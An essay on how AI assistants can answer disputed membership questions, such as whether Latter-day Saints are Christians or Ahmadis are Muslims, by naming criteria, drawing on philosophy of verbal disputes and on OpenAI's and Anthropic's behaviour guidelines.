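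Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians, and most survey researchers count them as Christians. Many evangelicals disagree, because they think a Christian must believe in the Trinity, the doctrine that Father, Son and Holy Spirit are one God in three persons. Nobody disputes that Latter-day Saints regard Jesus as their saviour, or that they believe the Father and the Son are separate beings.

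The student could also use this answer to work out how each side is likely to classify another church that rejects the Trinity, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses.

In a second case, a man writes that his mother's father was Jewish, that nobody else in his family was, and that he wants to move to Israel. He asks whether he is Jewish. The following answer names several criteria and is still a bad one:

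> Orthodox Judaism traces Jewish descent through the mother, the American Reform movement accepts descent from either parent if the child grows up with a Jewish identity, and many people consider themselves Jewish for cultural reasons.

It leaves out the one rule that determines whether he can move. A better answer starts with that rule:

> You can probably move to Israel. The Law of Return lets the grandchild of a Jew immigrate, so you will need documents showing your grandfather was Jewish. The law doesn't define you as a Jew, though, and neither would an Orthodox rabbi, because your mother wasn't Jewish. This matters if you hope to marry in Israel, where rabbinical courts control Jewish marriage. I'd check the current rules with an Israeli consulate, since some politicians want to end the right for grandchildren.

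The better answer mentions the Orthodox rule only because he might otherwise not learn about it until after he moved. It leaves out the Reform rule, which doesn't affect his plans.

### What remains when nobody may use the word

The theory behind this procedure comes from philosophers' work on verbal disputes, in which people agree about the facts and disagree only about words. In an example William James gave in 1907, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Some people say that the man goes round the squirrel, and others say he doesn't. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, behind it and on its other side. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

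In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this idea into a test, which he calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, their dispute is at least partly about something other than words. If they can't, it is purely verbal, except in the rare case where the language has no other words for the subject.

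When the parties offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with a separate term for each definition and marking the terms with subscripts. For Latter-day Saints, the terms could be "Christian-by-own-account", for anyone who sincerely claims to be a Christian, and "Christian-by-creed", for anyone who accepts the Nicene Creed. A Latter-day Saint and an evangelical critic would then probably respond like this:

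| Statement | Latter-day Saint | Evangelical critic |
|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saints are Christian-by-own-account | True | True |
| Latter-day Saints are Christian-by-creed | False | False |
| Latter-day Saints regard Jesus as their saviour | True | True |
| The Nicene Creed is wrong about God | True | False |
| Latter-day Saints' faith in Christ can save them | True | False |

They agree about both kinds of Christian but still disagree about the creed and salvation. Chalmers offers a rough test for whether such a disagreement is part of the original dispute. If the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they should also come to agree that the original is true, and the same should hold for falsity.

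The disagreement about the creed meets only half of this condition. If both women decided the creed is wrong about God, the evangelical would lose her reason for excluding Latter-day Saints. But if both decided it is right, the Latter-day Saint could still say that people who are mistaken about God's nature can be Christians. The disagreement about salvation comes closer to meeting the condition. An evangelical who uses "Christian" to mean someone Christ has saved would have to include Latter-day Saints if she thought their faith could save them. A Latter-day Saint who came to believe her faith could not save her might well stop calling herself a Christian.

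The dispute between these two women is therefore partly about salvation, which no survey or dictionary can settle. The same words can start a purely verbal dispute between other people. A demographer who counts Latter-day Saints as Christians and a Catholic canon lawyer who wants to know whether to baptise a convert may agree on every fact. Once they see that they apply different tests, neither has to give up anything. Chalmers stresses that whether a sentence is the subject of a verbal or a substantive dispute depends on who is disputing it and what else they agree about.

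He also points out that people can make the same claim and mean different things by it. A Latter-day Saint may say that Latter-day Saints are Christians because she follows Christ, while a pollster may say so because his coding manual lists her church under that heading. She would be wrong to cite his figures as support for her theology. An assistant that names the criterion lets its user avoid this mistake as well.

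The test can also show that a dispute is about something other than definitions. If the Muscogee chief and the Nation's highest court stopped using the word "citizen", they would still disagree about whether the Citizenship Board must give cards to Freedmen descendants before the voters amend the constitution. They disagree about who holds power under Muscogee law, so an assistant that presented the dispute as two ways of defining "citizen" would misreport it.

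### Arguing over how to use a word

Chalmers expects some people to object that they can agree about everything else and still disagree about which definition is the real one. He replies that it would be "fetishistic" to care about this for its own sake once the other questions have answers. But he makes a large exception for words with practical consequences. Whether an act counts as "torture" or "terrorism" can change how a community judges it, and the legal definition of "marriage" can change people's lives.

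Plunkett and Sundell (2013) developed a theory of disputes like these. In their simplest example, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking together. He says it is spicy, and she says it isn't. They may agree completely about how it tastes, but if they settle on calling it spicy, they will probably stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people seem to be describing something but are really advancing rival views about how to use a word.

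Plunkett and Sundell argue that many heated public disputes work this way. For example, callers to a sports radio programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. The callers all knew how fast he had run and what he had won. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that they disagreed about whether a horse should receive the honour that goes with the word "athlete".

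Their most serious example is waterboarding. One speaker calls it torture, following the United Nations definition, which covers severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or get information. The other says it is not, following a former US Justice Department definition that required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a major bodily function. Each is right by their own definition, but they still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners. An assistant that only listed the two definitions would leave out that disagreement, which is the reason people argue about the word.

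The chief objection to naming the criteria is that it may not settle the dispute. If people who argue about whether Latter-day Saints are Christian are negotiating over how to use the word "Christian", an answer that names their criteria only describes their disagreement.

Much of that argument seems to be a negotiation. Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, points out that a merely verbal dispute ends once the speakers understand each other's meaning, while a metalinguistic negotiation goes on. The Latter-day Saint church has explained that it does not claim to be Christian in the creedal sense, and critics who understand this have kept objecting. The critics want to keep the name for people who share what they regard as the central Christian doctrine, while Latter-day Saints want others to recognise their devotion to Christ. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep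 Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that calling a dispute merely verbal amounts to saying that people should drop it. An assistant that told either side "it's just a matter of definition" would be dismissing something they have reason to care about.

Defenders of naming the criterion can reply that most users haven't asked the assistant to settle the dispute. The student with the textbook wants to understand why people disagree about the church, and an accurate description gives her that. The objection is also weaker because a plain "yes" or "no" would put the assistant on one side of the dispute without settling it. Askell and colleagues argue for caution because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

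This reply works, but the procedure should also require the assistant to say what people fighting over a word hope to gain or protect by it. One more sentence in the answer to the student would be enough: "The argument continues because Latter-day Saints want to be recognized as followers of Christ, and their critics think that sharing the name 'Christian' with them would make the Trinity seem optional."

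Some users do ask how people ought to use the word. *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) separates disputes about how people use a word from disputes about how they should use it. An assistant can answer the descriptive question with survey results, but majority usage can't settle the normative one. Chalmers advises asking what role a word has to play and then which definition can play it. Polling organisations need a definition of "Christian" that interviewers can apply consistently, while a church choosing its ministers has good reason to test their beliefs. If the user has no particular role in mind, the assistant can explain the advantages and drawbacks of each definition and say that no fact about Latter-day Saints decides between them.

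A dispute may also involve a more important question than what a word means. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real disagreement about values. For instance, two Air Force commanders might both deny that Latter-day Saints are Christians and still disagree about whether that should affect a chaplain's promotion. An assistant can say that it should not, without first deciding what "Christian" means.

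Rudolph raises a harder problem, that one side may deny the dispute is about definitions. She discusses the *New York Times Magazine*'s 1619 Project, a collection of essays about slavery in American history. Its opening essay stated that protecting slavery was one of the main reasons the colonists declared independence. A group of historians demanded a correction, insisting that the claim was a factual error, not a matter of interpretation. Defenders replied that it was a matter of interpretation how many colonists, and which ones, must have shared a motive before a writer can attribute it to "the colonists".

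Evangelicals may object to criterion-naming answers in the same way. Many believe that whether someone is a Christian is a fact about that person's standing before God, which no definition can change. To them, "not a Christian by the creed's criterion" makes a fact sound like a convention. The assistant can partly meet this objection by reporting it, for instance adding that these evangelicals see the Trinity as essential to the faith itself and not just to the meaning of a word. But the procedure still isn't neutral on this point, because it treats the criterion as open to dispute, which these evangelicals deny.

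Rudolph thinks the side that calls such a dispute interpretive is usually right about that, but its interpretation may still be a bad one. She imagines someone who says that Sam, an adult American citizen, isn't an eligible voter because she owns no land. He knows the law but rejects its definition. An assistant should not list his criterion beside the legal one, because a person who asks whether Sam may vote needs to know what the law says. Rudolph also notes that when both speakers mean to follow the same official definition, their dispute becomes factual. If two people argue about whether a politician is a Cherokee Nation citizen, and both mean enrolment, they can check the Nation's roll to see who is right.

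### Answering within a framework

Naming the criterion is unnecessary when everyone in the conversation already knows it. Askell and colleagues write that Claude does not deceive anyone by answering accurately "within a framework whose presumption is clear from context". In their example, a user asks what a tarot card means, and Claude can explain it without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because both understand that the answer describes the practice of tarot reading. The user can still ask directly whether tarot works. Askell and colleagues urge more care with subjects such as alternative medicine, where an answer within the framework could lead to harm.

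For many membership questions, the wording or the setting makes clear whose criterion to apply. Someone who asks whether Orthodox law counts the son of a Jewish father and a non-Jewish mother as Jewish has named the framework. A Latter-day Saint who asks the assistant on a Catholic parish's website whether she needs baptism will expect the Catholic rule. Neither answer has to mention other views.

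Asked without context, "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" differs from a question about what a tarot card means because the framework itself is disputed. A tarot reader and a sceptic can agree on what the card is supposed to mean, but a Latter-day Saint and an evangelical disagree on what "Christian" means, and each may assume that the assistant shares their definition. If the assistant answers "no", meaning "not by the Nicene Creed", the Latter-day Saint will hear a judgment on her faith, while a curious student will take it as plain fact. Unlike the tarot user, the student won't know to ask a follow-up question, because she can't see from the answer that another definition exists.

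Other passages in the constitution support this reading. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implications. Answering "no" without naming the criterion could create such an impression, even if the answer is true by one criterion.

The same document rules out the opposite mistake. Askell and colleagues call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and they treat it as a breach of honesty. This clearly rules out answers like "people hold many sincere views". An answer that names the criteria can be exact without committing the assistant to a yes or a no. A good one tells the user whether Latter-day Saints are Christians by the creed, by their own account and by the usual method of pollsters. Askell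 and colleagues also allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself, so it need not say which definition it prefers.

Listing several criteria is evasive when the person's purpose already determines which one applies. "Only you can decide what being Jewish means to you" doesn't help the man who wants to move to Israel, and an assistant that said it to avoid a delicate subject would be showing the cowardice that Askell and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match their document.

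### Length, balance and order

A common complaint is that answers that name a criterion are too long, and they can be if the assistant lists every definition it knows. Askell and colleagues warn against padding and excessive caveats. To avoid them, the procedure allows the assistant to leave out criteria that make no difference to the user and combine those that give the same result, as in "Latter-day Saints and most survey researchers". The model answer for the student takes only three sentences. In a spoken reply, the assistant could shorten it to "They say they are, and most researchers agree, but many evangelicals don't, because Latter-day Saints reject the Trinity."

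Critics also worry about false balance, since readers may think a fringe view and a standard one have equal support if an answer gives each a sentence. Saying who holds each criterion reduces this risk, because "most scholars of nationalism" and "Vladimir Putin" do not sound equally authoritative on whether Ukrainians are a nation. The assistant can also leave out a criterion that its own supporters don't apply consistently. It should not treat a factual mistake as a criterion. For example, a DNA test does not make someone a Cherokee citizen under the rules of any of the three Cherokee governments, and the assistant should correct anyone who thinks it does.

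Listing a persecutor's criterion beside the victim's is more troubling. Victor Klemperer, a German scholar whose diaries record life under the Nazis, was the son of a rabbi and had converted to Protestantism. He considered himself German and thought the Nazis were un-German. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 classified him as a Jew because his grandparents were Jewish. It would be grotesque for an answer to present his view and the Nazi state's as two perspectives on his identity.

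Yet a historian can't explain what happened to Klemperer without that classification. It is the reason he had to move into a crowded "Jews' house" in 1940 and wear a yellow star from 1941. So the assistant should report a persecutor's criterion when the user needs to know what the persecutor did or might do, and it should include the consequences. When the user only wants to know what someone is, it can usually leave the criterion out. If a user in Canada asks whether Ahmadis are Muslims, for example, the assistant could answer:

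Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims and follow the Quran. Most Muslim religious authorities do not accept them as Muslims, because most Ahmadis believe their founder was a prophet, and these authorities hold that no prophet can come after Muhammad.

This answer includes the theological objection, which many Muslims hold sincerely and without wishing Ahmadis any harm. It leaves out Pakistan's penal code, under which Ahmadis can be imprisoned for calling themselves Muslims. The assistant should add this if the user is planning a trip to Lahore.

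An assistant can also suggest a verdict through the order and wording of an accurate answer. "Latter-day Saints claim to be Christians, but they reject the Nicene Creed" suggests that they are not Christians. "Some evangelicals refuse to call Latter-day Saints Christians, but Latter-day Saints follow Jesus Christ" suggests that they are. The verbs "claim" and "refuse" imply bad faith, and "but" gives more weight to the fact that follows it.

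Neutral verbs such as "consider" and "accept" solve part of the problem, but order is harder to make neutral because one view has to come first. A fixed order is better than a random one, which would balance out over thousands of conversations but still show each user only one version. The assistant could always begin with the claimant's own description, then say who disagrees and why. This gives claimants a small advantage, but it gives the same advantage to all of them, including those the assistant's developers or most of its users dislike. It also helps readers, who need to know what a group says about itself before they can follow an objection to it.

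### When there is no room for an explanation

Sometimes an assistant can't name the criterion, or it would be odd to do so, and it needs a default instead. The candidates give different results:

| Default | Latter-day Saint church: Christian? | Novelist with a family story of a Cherokee ancestor and no enrolment: Cherokee? | Ahmadi mosque: Muslim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own word | Yes | Yes, if she says so | Yes |
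| The wider group's rule | No single body can decide | No | No single body can decide |
| The usual classification by scholars and pollsters | Yes | Depends on the study | Yes |
| No label | Blank | Blank | Blank |

Accepting the claimant's word always gives an answer, but it puts the novelist on a list of Cherokee people based on an unchecked story. Applying the group's rule settles only the Cherokee case. Leaving the label out avoids mistakes but doesn't help a user who needs a completed list.

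Encyclopedia editors and journalists have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers. Under Wikipedia's manual of style, editors should describe a person or group with the term most common in reliable sources, or with the group's own term if it isn't clear which is most common. Wikipedia is stricter about categories, the one-line labels at the foot of an article. Editors may put a living person in a religious category only if that person has publicly identified with the religion and the religion is relevant to their public life. The stated reason is that category names "do not carry disclaimers or modifiers". An assistant could likewise require stronger grounds for calling someone a member of a group when it has less room to explain.

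News organisations often attribute a disputed label to somebody else. The BBC generally avoids calling a group "terrorist" in its own voice but reports that governments have designated it a terrorist group, so readers know whose criterion is being applied. The Associated Press advises journalists to ask disabled people how they want to be described, which gives priority to the person's own term when the choice is mainly about wording.

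Avoiding a label can also favour one side. *Torture at Times* (Desai et al., 2010) examined how American newspapers wrote about waterboarding. From the 1930s until the practice became an American controversy, the *New York Times* called it torture or implied that it was in 44 of 54 articles. Between 2002 and 2008, when American interrogators were known to have used it, the paper did so in 2 of 143. Its editors said they were staying out of a legal dispute, but they had changed their usage just when their own government was accused. In 2014 the paper announced that it would again use the word when interrogators had inflicted pain to get information. An assistant should therefore drop a label only if it would do the same in similar cases.

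Several American airlines broke this rule in 2018. After China's aviation regulator objected to websites that listed Taiwan as a country, they listed Taipei without a country but still named the country for cities such as Tokyo. The Pentagon was more even-handed when it removed the word "Christian" from every entry in its list of faiths.

These precedents suggest different defaults for the three most common situations.

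When an assistant mentions someone's group only in passing, it can usually choose a narrower term that nobody disputes. In a caption for a photograph of a senator, "a Latter-day Saint" tells readers more than "a Christian" and avoids the dispute over whether Latter-day Saints are Christians. "Deaf" and "Ahmadi" work in the same way. With such terms, the assistant doesn't need a default criterion for most captions and summaries.

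When a user demands a yes or a no, the assistant can often add a few words and still comply. If the question is whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, it can say, "Yes, by most researchers' definition, though many evangelicals disagree." If a computer program will read the reply and can process only one word, the best default for groups is the classification scholars and pollsters usually use, because it applies one rule to all groups and doesn't admit every group that claims membership. Under that classification, the answer for Latter-day Saints is "yes". Some answers need no qualification even when somebody disputes them. The assistant should answer "Are Ukrainians a nation, yes or no?" with a plain "yes", since most Ukrainians and most scholars of nationalism agree that they are.

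Databases need the most care, because people may rely on an entry for years without seeing how it was decided. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to sort 2,000 congregations into "Christian", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "other". The agent should first look for the database owner's definitions and check how earlier entries applied them. If it finds none, it can use the scholarly default for every row and tell the user so in one sentence when it finishes. An evangelical user who wants a different rule can ask for one. The agent should then apply that rule to every congregation and suggest a more exact column heading, such as "Accepts the Nicene Creed".

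An assistant that uses a ready-made list can apply a criterion that nobody in the conversation chose. ISO 3166, the international standard for country codes, lists Taiwan as a province of China because it follows United Nations terminology. An agent that copies the list into an address form will give every Taiwanese customer that label, although the user only wanted parcels to arrive and "Taiwan" alone is enough for an address.

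The scholarly default is unsuitable for records about individuals. An agent should not infer a customer's religion or ethnic origin from a surname or photograph, and European data protection law also restricts recording such details. The agent should enter what the person has said if the user has a legitimate need for it, and otherwise leave the field blank. When the entry determines who receives something, the person's statement is not enough. If a scholarship database has a field for tribal citizenship and an applicant has written only "Cherokee heritage", the agent should leave the field empty and tell the user which document is missing. The applicant can supply the document later, but a wrong entry could deprive her or someone else of the award before anyone notices.

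## Whether any answer can be neutral

An agent that leaves the tribal citizenship field empty has followed a careful rule, but the applicant may still lose the scholarship to someone who sent the right document. Cases like this lead some people to conclude that no answer to a contested membership question is neutral, because every answer helps somebody. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "neutral", which can describe four different things:

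- Neutral wording uses terms that don't imply a verdict.
- Neutral coverage gives each view a fair share of the attention.
- A neutral procedure applies the same rule to every group.
- A neutral effect leaves neither side better or worse off, for instance in what readers believe about the claimant.

### Two sentences about the Ahmadis

An assistant asked whether Ahmadis are Muslims can say that Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, and then that most Muslim religious authorities do not accept them as Muslims. The wording is neutral if it uses verbs such as "consider" and "accept".

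It is harder to judge whether the coverage is fair, because there is no agreed measure of a fair share, and both sides could complain. Ahmadis get about half of the answer, although they number perhaps 10 to 20 million among some two billion Muslims. But two sentences leave out the Lahore branch and the Muslims who accept Ahmadis despite what their clerics teach.

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the procedure is neutral. Suppose the same assistant answers with a plain "yes" when asked whether members of the Nation of Islam, an American movement that many Muslim authorities also reject, are Muslims. Neither answer contains a loaded word, but the assistant has treated two disputed groups differently without a reason.

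An answer saying that Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims but most Muslim authorities reject them is almost certainly not neutral in its effect. A reader who had never heard of Ahmadis may doubt their claim after learning that most authorities reject it. A Pakistani cleric could also object, perhaps rightly, that the same answer treats a settled matter as open.

The philosopher John Rawls drew a similar distinction for governments in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought a state could avoid aiming to favour one religion over another, but he considered neutrality of effect impracticable because any set of institutions will help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them. Similarly, an assistant's developers can't control what readers do with an accurate answer, but they have some control over its wording, coverage and procedure.

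### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues (2025) argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can't fully achieve neutrality, which they define as the absence of bias. People disagree about what a neutral position would be, so developers have no agreed point to aim for. Bias also enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way users interact with a system. For example, a model may learn about a small religious group mainly from outsiders' writing, because outsiders outnumber members. Precel and colleagues' estimate for Jewish American authors shows that this doesn't happen to every small group.

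Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try to approximate neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques. In a single answer, the assistant can refuse, respond without taking up the political point, present a range of reasonable views, or disclose the answer's bias. Other techniques apply to a whole system, such as treating all viewpoints uniformly or disclosing how the system works. The last relies on a variety of systems with different leanings, so that people can choose among them.

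Each technique has a drawback. If people could choose between a Latter-day Saint assistant and an evangelical one, each could give a plain answer about who is a Christian, but the student with the textbook would get the answer of whichever assistant her school had bought. An answer that names its criteria can present a range of reasonable views and state the tests behind them, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. The media scholar Daniel Hallin made a similar point about journalists in 1986, arguing that they try to be balanced only within a "sphere of legitimate controversy" and feel free to ignore or condemn views outside it.

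No way of drawing that boundary will satisfy the people it leaves out, but a developer can still draw it by a public rule that applies to everyone. For example, the rule could require people who use a criterion in one case to apply it to other cases too, and Putin's criterion for Ukrainians does badly under that rule.

Defenders of neutrality as a professional norm are less troubled by its impossibility because they regard it as a standard of conduct, like a doctor's duty not to let dislike of a patient affect the treatment, which still applies even though some doctors fail at it. The sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument for teachers in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*. He thought professors should not preach politics in the lecture room, because their students had to sit in silence and needed the course for their careers. He still expected professors to confront students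 with facts that were inconvenient for the students' own party and to explain what each position would commit them to.

Weber's argument applies fairly well to an assistant because, although users can answer back, many of them can't check what it tells them. A shared norm also lets people who distrust each other use the same service. For example, an evangelical and a Latter-day Saint can both rely on a librarian who finds them books without steering them.

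The librarian's neutrality has limits, however. The Dewey Decimal system, which many libraries use, gives seven of its ten divisions on religion to Christianity and places Latter-day Saints at 289.3, among the Christian denominations. A librarian can treat every visitor fairly and still send them to a shelf that reflects somebody's criterion for who counts as Christian. Librarians' norm of neutrality therefore gives an assistant good reason to word its answers carefully and treat groups alike, but it can't settle which classification developers should start from.

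### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, told the assistant never to steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether through manipulation, selective emphasis or refusing to discuss controversial topics. It told the assistant to focus on the positions with the strongest evidence when answering factual questions. On moral questions, the assistant was generally supposed to present laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

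A disputed membership question such as "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" doesn't fit well into either the factual or the moral category. An assistant that treats it as factual will probably follow the scholars and say yes, while one that treats it as moral will set out several views without choosing one. The answer therefore depends on how the assistant classifies the question, even though the facts about the church are the same either way.

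Two of OpenAI's instructions can also conflict. One was to give cultural context for less mainstream groups and represent them with respect. The other was to describe significant views fairly and give them attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". An assistant might need several sentences to represent a small group respectfully, but if most people reject that group, proportionate attention might allow hardly any.

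OpenAI illustrated respect with a user's question about what a jirga is and whether people still use them. Jirgas are councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the answer OpenAI approved, the assistant explains that people value these councils for locally trusted decisions, and notes criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. In the answer it rejected, the assistant says modern courts should probably replace them. The approved answer is better because the user didn't ask whether jirgas should be replaced. But the assistant ends that answer by stressing the councils' importance to their communities, and an Afghan woman who lost a dispute before a jirga might find that too favorable.

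OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so that the model's stance doesn't drift without the user noticing. The company also promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Outside developers have more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so even though the user may not know about the instruction. A church could similarly build an assistant that tells every visitor that Latter-day Saints aren't Christians. Visitors to the church's own website would probably guess whose view it was, but users of a general homework app that gave the same answer would not.

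OpenAI replaced this version in stages, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they want to hear. A Latter-day Saint who mentions her church in passing should therefore not get a more favourable account of the dispute than an evangelical would.

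*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison with the August version by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also tells the model to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. Where those norms allow several reasonable approaches, the model should briefly explain the important trade-offs if the user is likely to want to compare them. A model could apply that advice when helping someone choose a definition of "Christian" for a survey.

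Neither news report mentions a change to the rules on proportional attention or on refusing topics. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The two rules have probably survived in substance, although their October 2025 wording may not be current. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The older text had the same weakness. OpenAI illustrated when a model should avoid false neutrality with the question of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Asking whether Ahmadis are Muslims would have been more useful.

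In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues similarly say they want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. They ask it to be even-handed, to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should also by default not volunteer political opinions.

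The two companies differ more in method. OpenAI relies mainly on explicit rules, while Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate judgment, which they accept is less predictable and harder to evaluate. This matters because outsiders can check whether a procedure is neutral only by comparing how an assistant treats different groups. If Claude answers differently about Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses, a critic may struggle to tell whether it noticed a relevant difference or was inconsistent. A rule makes inconsistency easier to find, but it may require the same answer for a curious student and a convert who needs to know about baptism.

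OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and it has been cautious about promising a neutral result. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that the company removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a draft of its economic plan for the United States. A spokesperson said the company was streamlining the text and pointed to the Model Spec's commitment to objectivity. Dropping the phrase was sensible if "unbiased" means neutral in effect, because no company could keep that promise.

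### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should be truthful, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

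The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on putting the principles into contracts, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and must give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order covers federal purchases, not the answers students get from the public version of ChatGPT or Claude.

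The order's exception for judgments that users can see fits answers that name their criterion well. If an agency's assistant tells a chaplain that Latter-day Saints are Christians "by most researchers' definition", the chaplain can see which definition the assistant chose. A plain "no", based on a creed that the developer had chosen without telling users, would be much harder to defend under the order.

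The order is less even-handed in its examples of ideology. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma that models must not favour, and includes "transgenderism" among the concepts this covers. Whether trans women are women is a contested membership question, and the order identifies ideology on only one side of it. Its defenders can point out that it responded to real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order also cites a model whose answer opposed misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's rules include nearly the same case and give "Yes" as the correct one-word answer to whether misgendering would be acceptable. But a government can forbid such errors without naming one side's beliefs as ideology, and naming them gives a vendor that wants to keep its contract a reason to be more careful about offending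 one side than the other.

### When acceptance sets the share

OpenAI's rule on proportional attention had two measures, acceptance and evidence. On many questions the two agree. For example, the evidence has led nearly all researchers to accept that vaccines don't cause autism. In a membership dispute, evidence can show what Ahmadis believe but not which test of membership to apply. Acceptance is then the only measure left, so the majority that excludes a group also decides how much readers hear from it.

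Giving each side space strictly in proportion to its numbers would be absurd. Ahmadis make up at most about 1% of the world's Muslims, so they would get two words of a 200-word answer about whether they are Muslims. Nobody proposes this, but an assistant could be unfair in a milder way, such as by explaining the majority's reasons in detail and reducing the Ahmadis' reply to "Ahmadis disagree".

It is also unclear whose acceptance should count. Pew Research Center surveyed Muslims in 39 countries for *The World's Muslims* (2012). About half of Egyptian Sunnis said that Shia, the second-largest branch of Islam, are not Muslims. In Iraq and Lebanon, where many Sunnis and Shia live side by side, large majorities of Sunnis said that Shia are Muslims. These proportions may have changed since then.

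| Whose acceptance counts | Are Shia Muslims? |
|---|---|
| Egyptian Sunnis in 2012 | About half said no |
| Iraqi and Lebanese Sunnis in 2012 | Mostly yes |
| Shia themselves | Yes |
| Al-Azhar, Egypt's leading Sunni institution | Yes |
| Scholars of religion | Yes |

Mahmud Shaltut, the head of Al-Azhar, ruled in 1959 that Muslims may worship according to the main Shia school. In 2005 scholars from many countries, meeting in Jordan, declared that followers of eight schools of Islamic law are Muslims, and two of the eight are Shia. So about half of Egypt's Sunnis took a stricter view of who is a Muslim than Al-Azhar, their own leading authority.

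The survey shows what can go wrong if an assistant measures acceptance locally. It would tell an Egyptian that the status of Shia is doubtful and a Lebanese user that it isn't, so Shia would get the worst answer where they had the fewest neighbours to speak up for them. The results from Iraq and Lebanon don't establish that people accept a minority once they know it. Egypt differs from Iraq in many ways besides the size of its Shia population, and in the American polls on Latter-day Saints, people who knew a Mormon were slightly more likely to call the religion non-Christian.

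Wikipedia has a better rule. Its editors give each view weight in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and the policy explicitly excludes how common the view is among the general public. Under this rule, an assistant can tell an Egyptian user that Shia are Muslims, and mention the survey only if the user wants to know about public opinion or hostility towards Shia. The rule isn't perfect, because small or poor groups publish less, and outsiders wrote most of the "reliable sources" on some of them.

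Wikipedia also allows a minority view more space in an article about that view than in a general one, and an assistant can do the same. A short overview of Islam may leave the Ahmadis out, but a reply to a question about Ahmadis should include their own account and their reasons, however few Ahmadis there are, because they are a party to the dispute. The assistant can convey the balance of opinion with a phrase such as "most Muslim religious authorities", so it doesn't have to give one side less space.

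### Declining to answer

Even if every answer has some effect, saying nothing may not be neutral either. The philosopher Alan Montefiore gave an example in 1975 in which two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. He knows that the older child, who is stronger, will win if he stays out of it, so refusing to take part won't make the outcome any less one-sided.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, telling its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. A developer may block a topic merely to avoid bad publicity, but the refusal often does help preserve the status quo. An assistant that won't discuss Ahmadis leaves a Pakistani user with the classification in his passport form. The same refusal may have little effect in Canada, where the user can look up the answer elsewhere.

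There are still serious arguments for declining to answer. Muslims have argued for centuries over who belongs to Islam, and it isn't obvious why a company in California should take part. If its assistant gives the same verdict to hundreds of millions of people, the repetition could also settle a question that believers want to work out among themselves. American courts show similar restraint. In *Presbyterian Church v. Hull Church* (1969), the Supreme Court held that civil courts may not award church property by deciding which side has kept to the true doctrine.

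Ten years later, in *Jones v. Wolf*, the Supreme Court allowed judges to decide who owns a church building without ruling on doctrine. They could read deeds, contracts and church constitutions as they would any other legal document. An assistant can similarly decline to say who is a true Muslim and still explain what each side believes, what Pakistani law provides and what most researchers do. Declining in this limited sense still allows it to give an answer that names its criterion.

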